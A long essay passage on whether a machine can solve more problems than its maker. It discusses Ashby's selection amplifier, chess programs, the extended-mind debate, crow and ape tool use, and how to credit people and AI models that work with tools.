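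One stoker shovelling coal can keep every wheel in a factory turning, so the engineer is wrong about machines, though right about energy. The stoker's muscles supply the little energy needed to lift the coal into the furnace, and the coal releases far more when it burns. Neither stage creates energy, but the stoker's small effort controls a much larger amount of it.

Ashby wanted to amplify intelligence as machines amplify muscle power. He reckoned that a workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, while the machines he controls supply a thousand. A thinker whose intelligence was amplified by the same factor would have an IQ of a million. An IQ that high is meaningless, but the argument doesn't depend on the figure.

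### Solving as selecting

Ashby chose selection to play the part of energy in his amplifier. He started from the idea that answers are easy to produce, because any random process that runs for long enough will produce all of them. The equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so 73 binary digits are enough to specify one. Ashby imagined treating each collision in a cubic centimetre of air as a binary digit, set by whether a molecule turns left or right. He calculated that the equation would appear more than a hundred thousand times a second.

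Nobody could learn trigonometry this way, because the air spells out cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 2 just as often as cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1. A child doodling equations also produces false ones along with the true. With some mathematical experience, Ashby says, the child becomes "not more but less productive", because the child stops writing down the false ones. He thought geniuses were remarkable for their ability to throw out bad ideas, and that people were wrong to admire them for having many new ones, which a kaleidoscope or the entrails of a sheep can also supply.

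On this account, a solver has to select, from all the possibilities, one that meets the problem's standard. Ashby can treat invention as selection too, even though an inventor has no list of possible inventions to choose from. Such a list exists in principle, because a string of symbols can describe any design. But the list is so long that searching it is difficult in the way that inventing is.

### Selecting the selector

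Picking one of *N* equally likely things is a selection of log₂ *N* bits. In Ashby's example, he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000). Ashby concludes that some amplification has occurred, since a 1-bit selection has led to a 15.6-bit one.

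The example is less impressive than it looks, because Ashby already knew the names of two plumbers. Narrowing 50,000 entries to those two is worth log₂ 25,000, or 14.6 bits, which is exactly the amount the secretary seems to have added. The example does show that two people can select the same thing from very different sets, but a critic could say that the secretary merely looked up a name her employer supplied.

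Ashby's garden sieve is a better example. Suppose a gardener picks one of four sieves, a 2-bit selection, and shovels in 1,000 lumps of soil and stone. If each lump is as likely to stay in the sieve as to fall through, the sieve makes a 1,000-bit selection. Similarly, the directors of a large firm can appoint a personnel manager, who then selects all the other staff. The sieve and the manager can select more than the people who chose them because they come into contact with lumps and applicants that those people never examined.

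Ashby hoped to use this scheme on social problems. His example was a society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. Perhaps nobody knows how to organize such a society, but a statistician could tell whether one had been achieved. So Ashby proposed connecting the economy to a machine that keeps changing it until all three conditions hold. The designer chooses the conditions and builds the machine, which then rejects one state of the economy after another without further input from the designer.

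Ashby also proved a theorem about such systems, simplified here. Let *g*(*x*) be "pass" if state *x* meets the conditions and "fail" if it doesn't, and build the machine so that it always moves on from a state that fails. If the machine settles permanently in some state *x*\*, then *g*(*x*\*) must be "pass", since otherwise the machine would have moved on. He wrote that such systems "are not bounded by the powers of their designers". The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever settle.

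### The Homeostat

Ashby had already built a small machine of this kind, the Homeostat. It consisted of four boxes of electrical components, each with a needle, and every box affected the others. He designed it to keep all four needles steady in the middle. A bystander could set the connections at random, which might send the needles off to one side. The machine then tried one combination of settings after another inside the boxes until the needles came back to the middle and stayed there.

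The roughly 300,000 combinations came from a table of random numbers. Ashby did not work out beforehand which ones would restore the needles after any particular disturbance. Finding one that worked required about 18 bits of selection if there was only one, and somewhat less if there were several.

Ashby supplied the table, so one might object that all the variety came from him. He answered that a designer could replace the table with a source of random noise, such as a noisy vacuum tube, and cut off the noise as soon as the needles settled. The designer would then have supplied neither the right combination nor a list containing it.

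The Homeostat is a good answer to the claim that a device can select only what its designer selected, since it found combinations Ashby had never picked out, but it is poor evidence that a machine can solve a wider range of problems than its maker. Ashby could presumably have turned the same switches himself until the needles settled, and he could do many things the Homeostat could not. For a machine like it to solve problems "beyond the human intellect", the search would have to be too long for a person but short enough for the machine.

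### Whether the search would ever end

Ashby spent nearly half of the paper on the worry that the search would take too long. He used chess as an example, assuming that each side has ten men with about six possible moves each and that a machine has to consider each side's next two moves. He estimated that this gives about 6⁴⁰ possibilities. Checking them at a million a second would take nearly a billion billion years.

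This estimate is wrong because it is based on all ten pieces moving at once. A chess player moves one piece at a time and has about 60 choices each turn. Four turns allow 60⁴ possibilities, or about 13 million, which the machine would check in 13 seconds. But checking ten turns ahead would take it about 19,000 years.

According to Ashby, the most important way to shorten a search is to find the parts of an answer separately. For example, a thief might face a lock with 1,000 dials, each with 100 positions. If nothing happens until every dial is right, the thief may have to try all 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, combinations. Even a device that tried a million combinations every microsecond could need 10¹⁹⁸⁸ seconds. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, the thief needs at most 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second.

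The search is even faster if each test can rule out half of the remaining combinations. The thief would then need only log₂ 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 6,644, tests. Ashby pointed out that no such search can be faster, because it takes that many binary digits just to write the answer down.

He described several other ways to save time:

- *Using a model.* The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams worked out on paper where an unknown planet must be to disturb the orbit of Uranus. This led to the discovery of Neptune within months, when searching the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime.
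- *Following gradual changes.* If small changes in a design make small differences to how well it works, an engineer can keep moving in the direction of improvement. Ashby thought evolution would have been far slower if nature were less continuous.
- *Using past experience.* In a small example of his, a searcher needs about 3.6 trials on average if the solutions are scattered at random, and about 2.4 if experience has shown roughly where they lie.

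Ashby admitted that nobody can say anything about all problems, including whether they allow such savings. But he thought economies would often split into parts that a machine could adjust separately, because many economic variables stay constant for long periods. This argument is the weakest part of the paper, because two of the things he wanted the machine to set, investment in heavy industry and the gap between skilled and unskilled wages, plainly affect each other.

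Still, he was right that a huge number of possibilities does not make a search hopeless. Some people later raised a version of the same worry about conversation, arguing that no machine could learn it because even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. The blogger segyges replies in *counting arguments and ai* that nearly all of these are nonsense that a sensible program would ignore, and that the rest resemble one another. The same counting argument would also rule out the autocorrect on a phone, which does work.

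Machines eventually mastered chess, although Ashby thought it might be a misleading test for a mechanical brain because moving a rook by one square can completely change the value of a position.

### The chess player that outplays its designer

Ashby had earlier asked the same question about chess. At one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings on cybernetics, he spoke in 1952 about whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He proposed a machine that would vary its play at random and use feedback from the results to keep the variations that did well and drop the others. Its play could then become better than anything the designer knew how to put into it.

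Two of the engineers there, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, correctly objected that randomness adds no information. Suppose the machine tosses a coin to decide whether to bring its knights out early. The toss gives no evidence about whether this is a good idea. But if the machine then plays the game and loses, the loss is some evidence that the designer did not have. If wins and losses are equally likely and there are no draws, each result carries one bit of information. So although a random source alone does not make a machine clever, the objection does not rule out that random trials together with their results can.

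In the same year Ashby published *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* in a philosophy journal. Conant (1981) reprinted it in *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, next to the paper on the amplifier. The introduction to that part of the book, *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, explains that Ashby was responding more broadly to the argument from design, which holds that living things show design and so must have had a designer, since nothing can contain more design than its maker put into it. Ashby replied that a machine can contain more if it learns from experience, and that its true designer is then both its builder and the environment that sends it information.

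Ashby thought of brains in a similar way. In a passage quoted in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, he describes genes as providing a mechanism that tends to adapt to whatever environment acts on it. Genes don't need to contain a map of the town where a child will grow up, because the child can learn the streets by walking around.

If a mediocre player builds a machine that learns from its environment to play brilliantly, the machine plays better than its maker, even though the environment deserves part of the credit. A defender of the ceiling might object that the machine has not exceeded the designer and the environment combined, which together resemble Descartes's total cause, but the ceiling claim is only about the maker.

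Ashby's answer is incomplete, though, because some machines improve with hardly any help from an environment. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. The result of each game followed from the rules of Go, the program and its random numbers. Strictly, then, the games contained no information about Go that wasn't already in the rules, which the designers knew. The program still became far better at Go than they were, because it worked out consequences of the rules that they hadn't. So a machine can gain ability from computation as well as from information. Ashby's measure in bits doesn't distinguish between having enough information to answer a question and having worked out the answer.

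### Specifying success without knowing the moves

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued for Ashby's conclusion in a post, *Building Something Smarter*. The summary on a later discussion page, *[SEQ RERUN] Building Something Smarter*, ends: "It's been done. It's not paradoxical."

Deep Blue beat Kasparov, although its programmers were much weaker players than he was. They needed to know the rules of chess and what counts as winning, but not which moves would win, because they wrote a program to search for those moves. Yudkowsky thinks the idea that a program can outplay its programmers seems paradoxical because people picture a computer as a tape recorder for its programmers' thoughts. If programmers only stored a good move for every position they could think of, the program would indeed play no better than they do, and it would almost immediately reach a position with no stored move.

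Building a program that plays better than you do means giving up some ability to predict what it will do. If you could always predict a stronger player's next move, you could make the same moves and would be just as strong. You can still predict that the stronger player will probably win. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof of the general claim that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans.

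Deep Blue is a slightly less pure example than Yudkowsky suggests, because its makers had to supply a good deal of knowledge about which positions are promising, as well as the definition of a win. The program could seldom search all the way to checkmate, so it needed a formula for judging unfinished positions. Its builders spent most of the time between its two matches with Kasparov on this formula. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* reports that a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, had worked full-time since August 1996 on testing and developing the program's chess knowledge. Specifying what counts as success can therefore be a large part of the work. But Benjamin was weaker than Kasparov too, so Deep Blue still exceeded its makers at chess.

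Yudkowsky and Ashby also disagree about where the selection happens. Ashby left most of it to trial and error. Yudkowsky points out that if engineers test four designs and keep the best, the test contributes at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Nearly all of the selection must have happened earlier, when the engineers chose those four to test out of countless possible designs. He concludes that a designer can have a "pretty damn good idea" that something will work before anyone tries it.

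A reader on the discussion page replied that a pretty good idea is not knowledge, and that engineers also learn from a test whether their best attempt is good enough to trust, or whether they should spend more on it or give up. Another reader thought the difference was only between certainty and near certainty. A further reply is that engineers know what to try largely because other people have tested materials, engines and earlier designs.

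Yudkowsky's calculation suits a machine that people design by hand, such as Deep Blue, much better than one that learns. A program that plays a million games against itself has run a million tests, which can provide far more selection than a choice among four designs. The designer's own thinking may then account for only a small part of the program's final skill, much as Ashby expected.

### Whether recognizing a solution is easier than finding one

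Ashby and Yudkowsky both rely on success being easier to recognize than to achieve. To guide the search, the maker, the machine or the world has to provide a test that separates good answers from bad ones. Many problems have an easy test. Finding two large prime numbers that multiply to give a particular 600-digit number may be hopeless, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair at once. The same is true of 3-SAT when a formula has a solution, because a program can check proposed values by putting them into the formula.

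For problems whose answers can be checked quickly, no one knows whether finding an answer is ever much harder than checking it. This is the question of P versus NP. If P equals NP, then whenever a program can check answers quickly, another program can find them reasonably quickly too. That would not undermine Ashby's scheme, which needs answers to be easy to recognise and would work better if they were also easy to find.

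For other problems, checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. The obvious way to check the product of two eight-digit numbers is to multiply them again. Finding the best move in chess is similar. A beginner who sees Kasparov's move cannot tell that it is the best, and proving it might take as much analysis as finding it. But a beginner can recognize checkmate, so the builder of a chess program can judge it by the games it wins. The builder of a calculator can check the method and a sample of the products. Both makers trust individual answers without checking them because the process that produces them has passed a test the makers could carry out.

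Recognizing a solution can even be harder than finding one. For example, the problem might be to write down a million binary digits that have no description much shorter than themselves. Tossing a coin a million times will almost certainly solve it, but no program can check such answers in general, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Ashby's kind of machine would not help with this problem, because it has to recognize a solution before it can stop.

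Practical problems raise a different difficulty, because the test a maker writes down may not capture what the maker wants. The mathematician George Dantzig once programmed a computer to find a diet for losing weight without feeling hungry. He assumed that food is filling in proportion to its weight, not counting the water in it. The computer recommended hundreds of gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. This was an excellent answer by the standard Dantzig had given the computer, but he could see that it was absurd and changed the program.

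Ashby's economic machine would face the same trouble on a larger scale. A police state might meet all three of his conditions, and he presumably would not have wanted one. The machine would also have to test its policies on real people, or on a model that people had reason to trust, and a policy's effects may take years to appear. Dantzig needed only common sense to reject the vinegar. If a machine proposed an economic policy that no economist could have thought of, its makers might have no comparable way to tell whether the policy was brilliant or absurd.

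## Whether a problem solved with a tool counts as solved by its user

Suppose Ashby's economic machine had worked, and a government had used it to reduce unemployment and crime. Most people would say that the government had solved the problem, even if no minister understood how. Tool credit turns this way of speaking into a general rule that a problem solved with a tool counts as solved by the people who used it.

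It is hard to dispute that a problem solved with a simple tool counts as solved by its user. A carpenter, for example, gets the credit for driving in a nail with a hammer. This is more open to doubt when the tool carries out most of the steps, as a calculator does.

### Intelligence stored in tools

The psychologist Richard Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, distinguishes two things that people call intelligence. One is working out answers, which IQ tests are supposed to measure. The other is a stock of answers, as in "military intelligence". By analogy with energy, he calls the first *kinetic intelligence* and the second *potential intelligence*. The more someone has of the second, the less they need of the first. A child who knows by heart that 12 × 12 = 144 doesn't have to work it out, though somebody once did. Gregory admits the analogy is imperfect, because using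 knowledge doesn't normally diminish it.

Tools can store potential intelligence too. Gregory's example, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett takes up in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), was a pair of scissors. Someone with scissors can more quickly and safely find a good way to cut something than someone without them, because the inventor has already done much of the thinking. Dennett calls tool use a "two-way sign of intelligence" because it takes intelligence to recognize and look after a tool, let alone make one, and the tool also gives intelligence to anyone who receives it.

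Dennett counts words among the most important tools because language lets each of us benefit from other people's thinking. Without everything learned from others, including numerals and long multiplication, a mathematician could do very little mathematics. This is a good reason to accept some version of the view that a problem solved with a tool counts as solved by its user, since otherwise almost nobody has ever solved anything.

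But one part of Dennett's sign can be present without the other. A tailor who picks scissors out of a drawer of kitchen utensils deserves credit for a sensible choice, but not for the idea of joining two blades at a pivot. In Gregory's terms, a gift of scissors increases the tailor's potential intelligence but not the kinetic kind. We should count both kinds when we want to know what the tailor can get done, but when we ask how clever the tailor is, we usually mean the kinetic kind. Block's look-up table is the extreme case, because it stores every reply and has almost nothing to work out.

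### Otto's notebook

The child's 144 is stored in the head, and it isn't obvious why it should matter if the child keeps it on a card instead. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that the location sometimes makes no difference. In their best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook plays the same part in his life as memory does in hers.

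They make a similar argument about thinking, using the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to move a shape they already know fits. If players had half a second per shape, they could make this check only by pressing the button.

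Clark and Chalmers compare the button to a hypothetical brain implant that turns the image just as fast. They think we would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and that we have no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull. They say actions like pressing the button demand a "spread of epistemic credit".

One might object that Otto can lose his notebook, whereas real thinking uses only what we can take anywhere. They reply that Inga loses access to her memory when she is asleep or drunk, and that a resource only has to be there in most of the situations that call for it. Otto's notebook is a clear case, in their view, because it has four features:

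- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically trusts what he finds.
- He accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there. (They are unsure whether this one is necessary.)

By these standards, an engineer who always carries a calculator has a better claim to its answers than someone who borrows one for a single sum. Clark and Chalmers therefore support crediting users with what their tools solve, but only for some tools. They also regard Otto as a system that includes his notebook, so the credit goes to that whole system. Their argument gives no share to the notebook's manufacturer, who isn't connected to it as Otto is.

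### The pencil that thought

Fred Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, their reply to Clark, with a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, inferring that something is part of a mind because it is closely connected to one. Nerves are connected to muscles and make them contract, but they aren't part of the muscles.

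The joke is a little unfair. No single brain cell thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, yet brain cells are part of what does the thinking. And besides connection, Clark and Chalmers require that the process outside the head be one we would call thinking if it happened inside.

That requirement needs a standard for what counts as thinking, and Adams and Aizawa offer one. They hold that thought involves *nonderived content*, meaning that does not come from a social convention. A stop sign and the writing in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people agreed on it, whereas a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. The shapes on the Tetris screen don't represent anything, because they are themselves the shapes that the player has to turn.

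Clark had replied that some thoughts depend on convention as well. For example, we can picture two overlapping circles to represent the members that two sets share, and the overlap means this only by convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that this confuses history with meaning. Nobody could have pictured a car before somebody invented cars, but the inventor did not decide what makes a mental picture a picture of a car. This seems right, though they still need to explain how thoughts get their meaning. They refer to several theories and admit that psychology has no settled view of what makes a process cognitive.

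Their other argument is that brains and devices process information differently, which is supposed to explain why brains can handle language and recognize faces in varied conditions while devices cannot. The examples are out of date, because their list of devices includes personal computers and mobile phones, which can now do both. Phones may still do these things differently from brains, but we can no longer infer that from what phones cannot do.

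In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (a different Adams) and Maher deny that the main argument for extended minds commits the fallacy, but they think the accusation raises a good question about when thinking spreads across a person and a tool. They answer that the whole system must take responsibility for what it does with meanings. A similar requirement matters even to people who don't care where the mind ends. A pupil who multiplies 12 by 12 on a calculator, sees 1,440 and realizes that a finger must have slipped is taking responsibility for the answer. A pupil who copies down 1,440 is not, and has a much weaker claim to have solved even the sums that come out right.

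Even if Fred Adams and Aizawa are right that a tool is not part of its user's mind, the user could still get credit for solving a problem with it. A car is not part of its driver, but someone who drives to Leeds has still travelled there. If Clark and Chalmers are right that a tool can be part of the mind, the solver is the larger system of person and tool, and we can still ask how much of the work the person did.

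### A novice with a machine and an expert without one

If users get full credit for what their tools do, a beginner with an excellent machine solves more than an expert who has none. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) illustrates this with a story. Fred is a Stone Age toolmaker who, after a long apprenticeship and years of frustrating experiments, makes the sharpest and most reliable axes of his time. George lives in the year 3000 and pushes buttons in an automated factory that makes far better tools than Fred's, very quickly. When George stops paying attention, the factory becomes less efficient but keeps running.

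Many people would call Fred more intelligent than George, but George is easily the more intelligent if we measure by output. Barack and Jaegle think the question is badly posed. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition belongs to an agent in a context, never to the agent alone. They call this thesis *extended intelligence*.

Barack and Jaegle compare an agent to one part of an electric circuit. A battery, a wire and a socket together will light any bulb that someone screws in, but no one or two of them have this disposition. They think a person's abilities are similar. They imagine Otto wandering around Manhattan without his notebook. He takes wrong turns, but eventually reaches the museum because the regular grid of streets limits where he can go. A man with the same illness who loses his phone in the woods never finds his car.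 Even Otto's "unaided" navigation therefore depends on the streets.

An obvious difficulty, which they call profound, is that a system can need something that isn't part of it. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant. Likewise, the streets might be something an intelligent person needs rather than part of what is intelligent. They suggest leaving out whatever the agent needs for all kinds of task. Otto needs oxygen to find the museum, but he also needs it to play tennis and do sums, so oxygen doesn't count.

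This test seems to give the wrong result for general-purpose tools. If someone uses a phone for directions, arithmetic, remembering birthdays and nearly everything else, the test implies a weaker case for counting the phone as part of the system than for counting a calculator used only for the annual tax return. Clark and Chalmers's test implies a stronger case for the phone, which is more plausible. Barack and Jaegle acknowledge that their conditions will not settle every case.

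They also conclude that intelligences are *incommensurable*, meaning that no single scale ranks different agents in different contexts. On this view, it makes no sense to call one person more intelligent than another in general, and "artificial general intelligence" is incoherent unless someone specifies the tasks and the context. This agrees with what Chilson and Schwitzgebel say about putting all minds on one line, but goes further, because even the same person in two settings counts as two systems.

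Barack and Jaegle do allow comparisons on a fixed task in a fixed context, which resolves most of the worry about novices. Suppose a tester gives an expert and a novice 100 problems without a machine, then 100 similar problems with one. The table shows invented results.

| Person | Solved without the machine | Solved with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 60 | 97 |
| Novice | 10 | 95 |

The novice scores higher only if we compare the novice's 95 with the machine to the expert's 60 without it. The expert scores higher when both have the machine and when neither does. The table also shows that the user may contribute little once the machine is good. If the machine would have solved 95 problems on its own, the novice contributed nothing and the expert contributed two.

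Chen's objection about the robot still applies if we measure a person's intelligence by aided range, because the novice would become more intelligent just by buying the machine. It is more sensible to report the aided and unaided ranges separately and not to call the aided one the person's own intelligence.

Barack and Jaegle could object that the expert in the first column isn't unaided, since the expert still has a language, a familiar notation and a quiet room. This is true, but the comparison only requires the tester to take away the machine, and both people can keep everything else.

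### Chimpanzees, crows and wire

Researchers who study animals have to separate the user's contribution from the tool's in much the same way. They are interested in how a chimpanzee came to choose or make a stick, not in the stick's length.

The most famous early case is Sultan, a captive chimpanzee studied by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler about a century ago. Sultan joined two pieces of bamboo into a pole long enough to reach bananas outside the cage. Köhler called this insight because the solution came suddenly. But *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (von Bayern, Danel and colleagues, 2018) points out that Sultan had handled the pieces for over an hour, and that a person had given him a hint by poking a finger into the hollow end of one. Sultan also didn't immediately repeat the trick the next day. The paper adds that the word "insight" describes the sudden change without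 explaining it.

In 2002, a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty seemed to do better. Her species, which lives in the Pacific, uses sticks to extract food. Betty and a male were choosing between a hooked and a straight wire to lift a small bucket of meat out of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial, the male took away the hooked wire, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and used it to lift out the bucket.

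In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik then gave the birds only a straight piece of garden wire, 9 centimetres long. They counted a trial as valid if a bird got the food before dropping the wire irretrievably into the pipe. In nine of the ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire and got the food with it. In the other, the male got the food with the straight wire. Betty usually tried the straight wire first. She then held one end in her feet or wedged it in sticky tape, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. She had used ready-made hooks before, but her only known experience with bendable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier.

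The male never bent a wire, but in three trials he stole the food that Betty had lifted out. If the problem was to get meat, he solved it, though nobody has suggested that this shows he understood hooks. A broad enough rule for crediting users with what their tools do would count Betty as his tool.

Betty's achievement later looked less remarkable. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from plant stems, and ten of them bent the shafts. Most held the stem under a foot and pulled with the bill, but one wedged it upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, much as Betty had done. The stems are springy, so the birds have to bend them hard, and the same movements would put a pronounced bend in soft wire. Researchers had caught Betty in the wild when she was young, so she may have been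 following a routine that her species already had.

Rutz and his co-workers don't claim to have shown that Betty lacked understanding. They regret that the original experiment had no control in which a straight wire would have worked. If she had bent the wire then too, the bending would have been weak evidence that she saw the need for a hook.

*A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006) partly fills the gap with a later experiment. It reports that Betty received unfamiliar strips of aluminium, some of which she had to bend and others straighten. She quickly found new ways to bend them, and made the right change in four of the five trials that required straightening. Five trials is a small number, but a bird that could only repeat a bending routine should have failed them.

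*Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* reports that children up to the age of five fail a version of Betty's hook-making task, and most succeed only at eight. Five-year-olds can solve many problems that a crow can't, so success at one tool problem is a poor guide to the range of problems an animal can solve. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* (Laumer, Call and colleagues, 2018) reports that captive orangutans also made hooks, even though orangutans are not known to make them in the wild.

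### Tools made of several pieces

The experiment by von Bayern and colleagues has better controls than Betty's. Eight wild-caught crows first learned to push food out of a transparent box with a long stick. The researchers then replaced the long sticks with pieces that were each too short to reach the food, such as the barrels and plungers of syringes. Four birds joined a thin piece to a hollow one and pushed out the food, each within six minutes of handling the pieces. One combined the pieces correctly on its first try, and the others did so after three, seven and ten failed attempts. All four soon did the same with drinking straws.

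Next, to test whether the birds simply enjoyed joining things, the researchers sometimes put the food close enough to reach with a single piece. The birds went straight to a joined tool in 79.2% of trials when the food was far away and in 29.2% when it was near. When each bird's results were analysed separately, the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four. Finally, the researchers supplied shorter pieces, so that two were no longer enough. One of the three crows tested, Mango, made tools of three and four pieces.

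New Caledonian crows are naturally inclined to poke sticks into holes, so the first joined tool could have been an accident. The researchers think this unlikely, because the birds pushed the pieces together slowly and with force, then took the result straight to the box. That inference is reasonable, but we still don't know what went on in the birds' heads, which the researchers call "opaque".

### Wasps, beavers and fixed routines

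Much simpler animals use tools as well. An antlion larva digs a pit in loose sand and throws sand at insects that try to climb out. A digger wasp closes its burrow by pounding the entrance with a stone. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan thought some people would call the wasp's behaviour rational. Later researchers were less impressed, because the wasps all do it in much the same way.

A routine like this can produce excellent work. Dennett imagines a child who watches a weaverbird build a nest and then copies every step. The two nests could be identical, although the child probably understands the whole project and the bird may be following a set of separate routines. We can tell the difference by changing the circumstances. When the researcher Wilsson played recordings of running water to beavers, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. That was a reasonable solution if the problem was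 to muffle an unpleasant noise, but useless for repairing a dam.

Examples like these suggest three signs of intelligent tool use. The tool or its use is new to the animal, the animal changes what it does when the task changes, and the result suits the problem. The table applies them to some of the cases.

| Case | New to the animal? | Changes with the task? | Suits the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
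| Wasp pounding its burrow | no | little evidence | yes, in the usual setting |
| Beavers and loudspeakers | new object, old response | no sign of it | not as dam repair |
| Betty's hooks | new material, perhaps an old technique | yes, in a few later trials | yes |
| Crows joining pieces | yes | yes, clearly in two of four birds | yes |

Neither novelty nor fit is enough on its own. A monkey that bangs a keyboard is doing something new, and the wasp's pounding suits its burrow perfectly. Fit also comes in degrees. *Tool making cockatoos adjust the lengths but not the widths* describes a study of two crows that made tools for holes of different depths. Their first tools were about the same length whatever the depth, but their next ones were longer if the food was far away. The crows may have responded sensibly to failure instead of judging the depth in advance, but even that is more than a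 fixed routine would do.

In their review *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, Colbourne and Auersperg (2025) argue against dividing animals into flexible tool users and rigid ones. Woodpecker finches in the Galápagos inherit a tendency to use sticks, but five young ones worked out how to lever food upwards in an artificial tree trunk, a technique of no use to them in the wild. Goffin's cockatoos have no known inherited tendency to use tools, and their beaks are badly shaped for holding them, yet some make several kinds. Recent work suggests that various insects use objects more flexibly than people assumed, though there has been little research on this.

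They think Betty still deserves some credit. If she did use an old routine, she applied it to a new material for a new purpose, since wild crows bend the shaft of a tool that already has a hook. This seems fair, because people invent things in the same way, and we don't think less of an engineer for starting with a familiar technique.

Their review also gives some support to Barack and Jaegle. Wild bonobos use far fewer tools than wild chimpanzees, but in zoos and sanctuaries the two species use tools of similar variety and complexity. An observer who saw bonobos only in the forest would badly underestimate the range of tools they can use.

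Tool credit alone doesn't distinguish among these animals. The wasp closed the burrow and Betty got the meat, so both solved their problems, but they differ in how much of the solution they worked out themselves. Natural selection supplied nearly all of the wasp's, much as Block's programmers supplied the replies in his table. This suggests a modest version of tool credit that both sides could accept, in which users get credit for what they achieve with a tool, but the achievement shows their intelligence only to the extent that they had to choose, make, adapt or direct the tool.

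### Testing with and without tools

School examiners already test pupils both with and without a tool. In England, the main mathematics examination at 16 has three papers, and pupils may use a calculator in two of them. The paper without calculators tests whether they can do arithmetic. In the others, every pupil can multiply accurately, so the marks depend more on knowing what to multiply. Barack and Jaegle say that the same exam with and without a calculator is two different tasks, because each calls for different skills. The examiners evidently agree, but they still add the marks together.

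AI developers often publish two scores for the same test, one with tools such as web search or a program for running code, and one without. They have done this for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The score without tools better reflects what the model knows and can work out, while the score with tools is closer to what a customer will get.

However, the label "with tools" can hide an important difference. A model that looks up an answer somebody else posted resembles the crow that stole Betty's meat. A model that writes a program to solve an unfamiliar problem, runs it and corrects the mistakes is more like Betty, and the program is good evidence of the model's ability. A third case is help that people prepare in advance, such as the adapted set-up that raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Testers should therefore report who supplied the tools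 as well as whether the model had any.

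## What "solves more problems than its maker" can mean

Scoring the maker and the artefact separately with and without tools also helps in assessing the ceiling claim, because the artefact can score higher than its maker in one comparison and lower in another.

Suppose a tester gives a maker and its artefact the same list of problems, all weighted equally. The maker solves 100 unaided and the artefact solves 150. Both solve 60 of the problems, leaving 40 that only the maker solves and 90 that only the artefact solves. Between them they solve 40 + 60 + 90 = 190.

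Which of them solves more depends on who may use whom:

| Who may use the other? | Maker | Artefact | Who is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 100 | 150 | artefact, by 50 |
| only the maker | 190 | 150 | maker, by 40 |
| only the artefact | 100 | 190 | artefact, by 90 |
| both | 190 | 190 | nobody |

### Who gets help

If neither may use the other, the artefact solves more problems than its maker, so the ceiling claim is false in this case. With other numbers the maker would have solved more, so comparing a real maker with a real artefact requires testing both.

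If the maker can use the artefact but the artefact gets no help, the artefact can never solve more problems than the maker, because the maker can hand it every problem. Even if the artefact could solve a million problems and the maker only one unaided, the maker would still score at least a million. This comparison therefore can't show which of them solves more alone.

Even this result assumes that handing over a problem costs nothing. In a game of chess with one minute per player, someone who has to type in each move and copy out the reply could lose on time to the same program playing alone. It also assumes that the maker knows when to trust the artefact. A maker who answers every problem and overrules the artefact whenever they disagree is back to 100. (The true total could also be higher than 190, because some problems, such as a complicated tax return, may need both a person who understands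 the form and a machine that does the sums.)

The case in which only the artefact gets help is fairly common, though people seldom consider it. A customer service program that passes difficult calls to a person is using that person as a tool. If a maker with its artefact can solve at least as much as the artefact alone, then by the same reasoning no maker alone can solve more than an artefact that can call on its maker. Makers usually direct their artefacts, but that doesn't establish the ceiling, because the person in charge is often not the one who solves the most problems.

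If the maker and the system it built may each use the other, they always tie, because we are testing the same pair both times. The ceiling claim then holds, but only for that reason.

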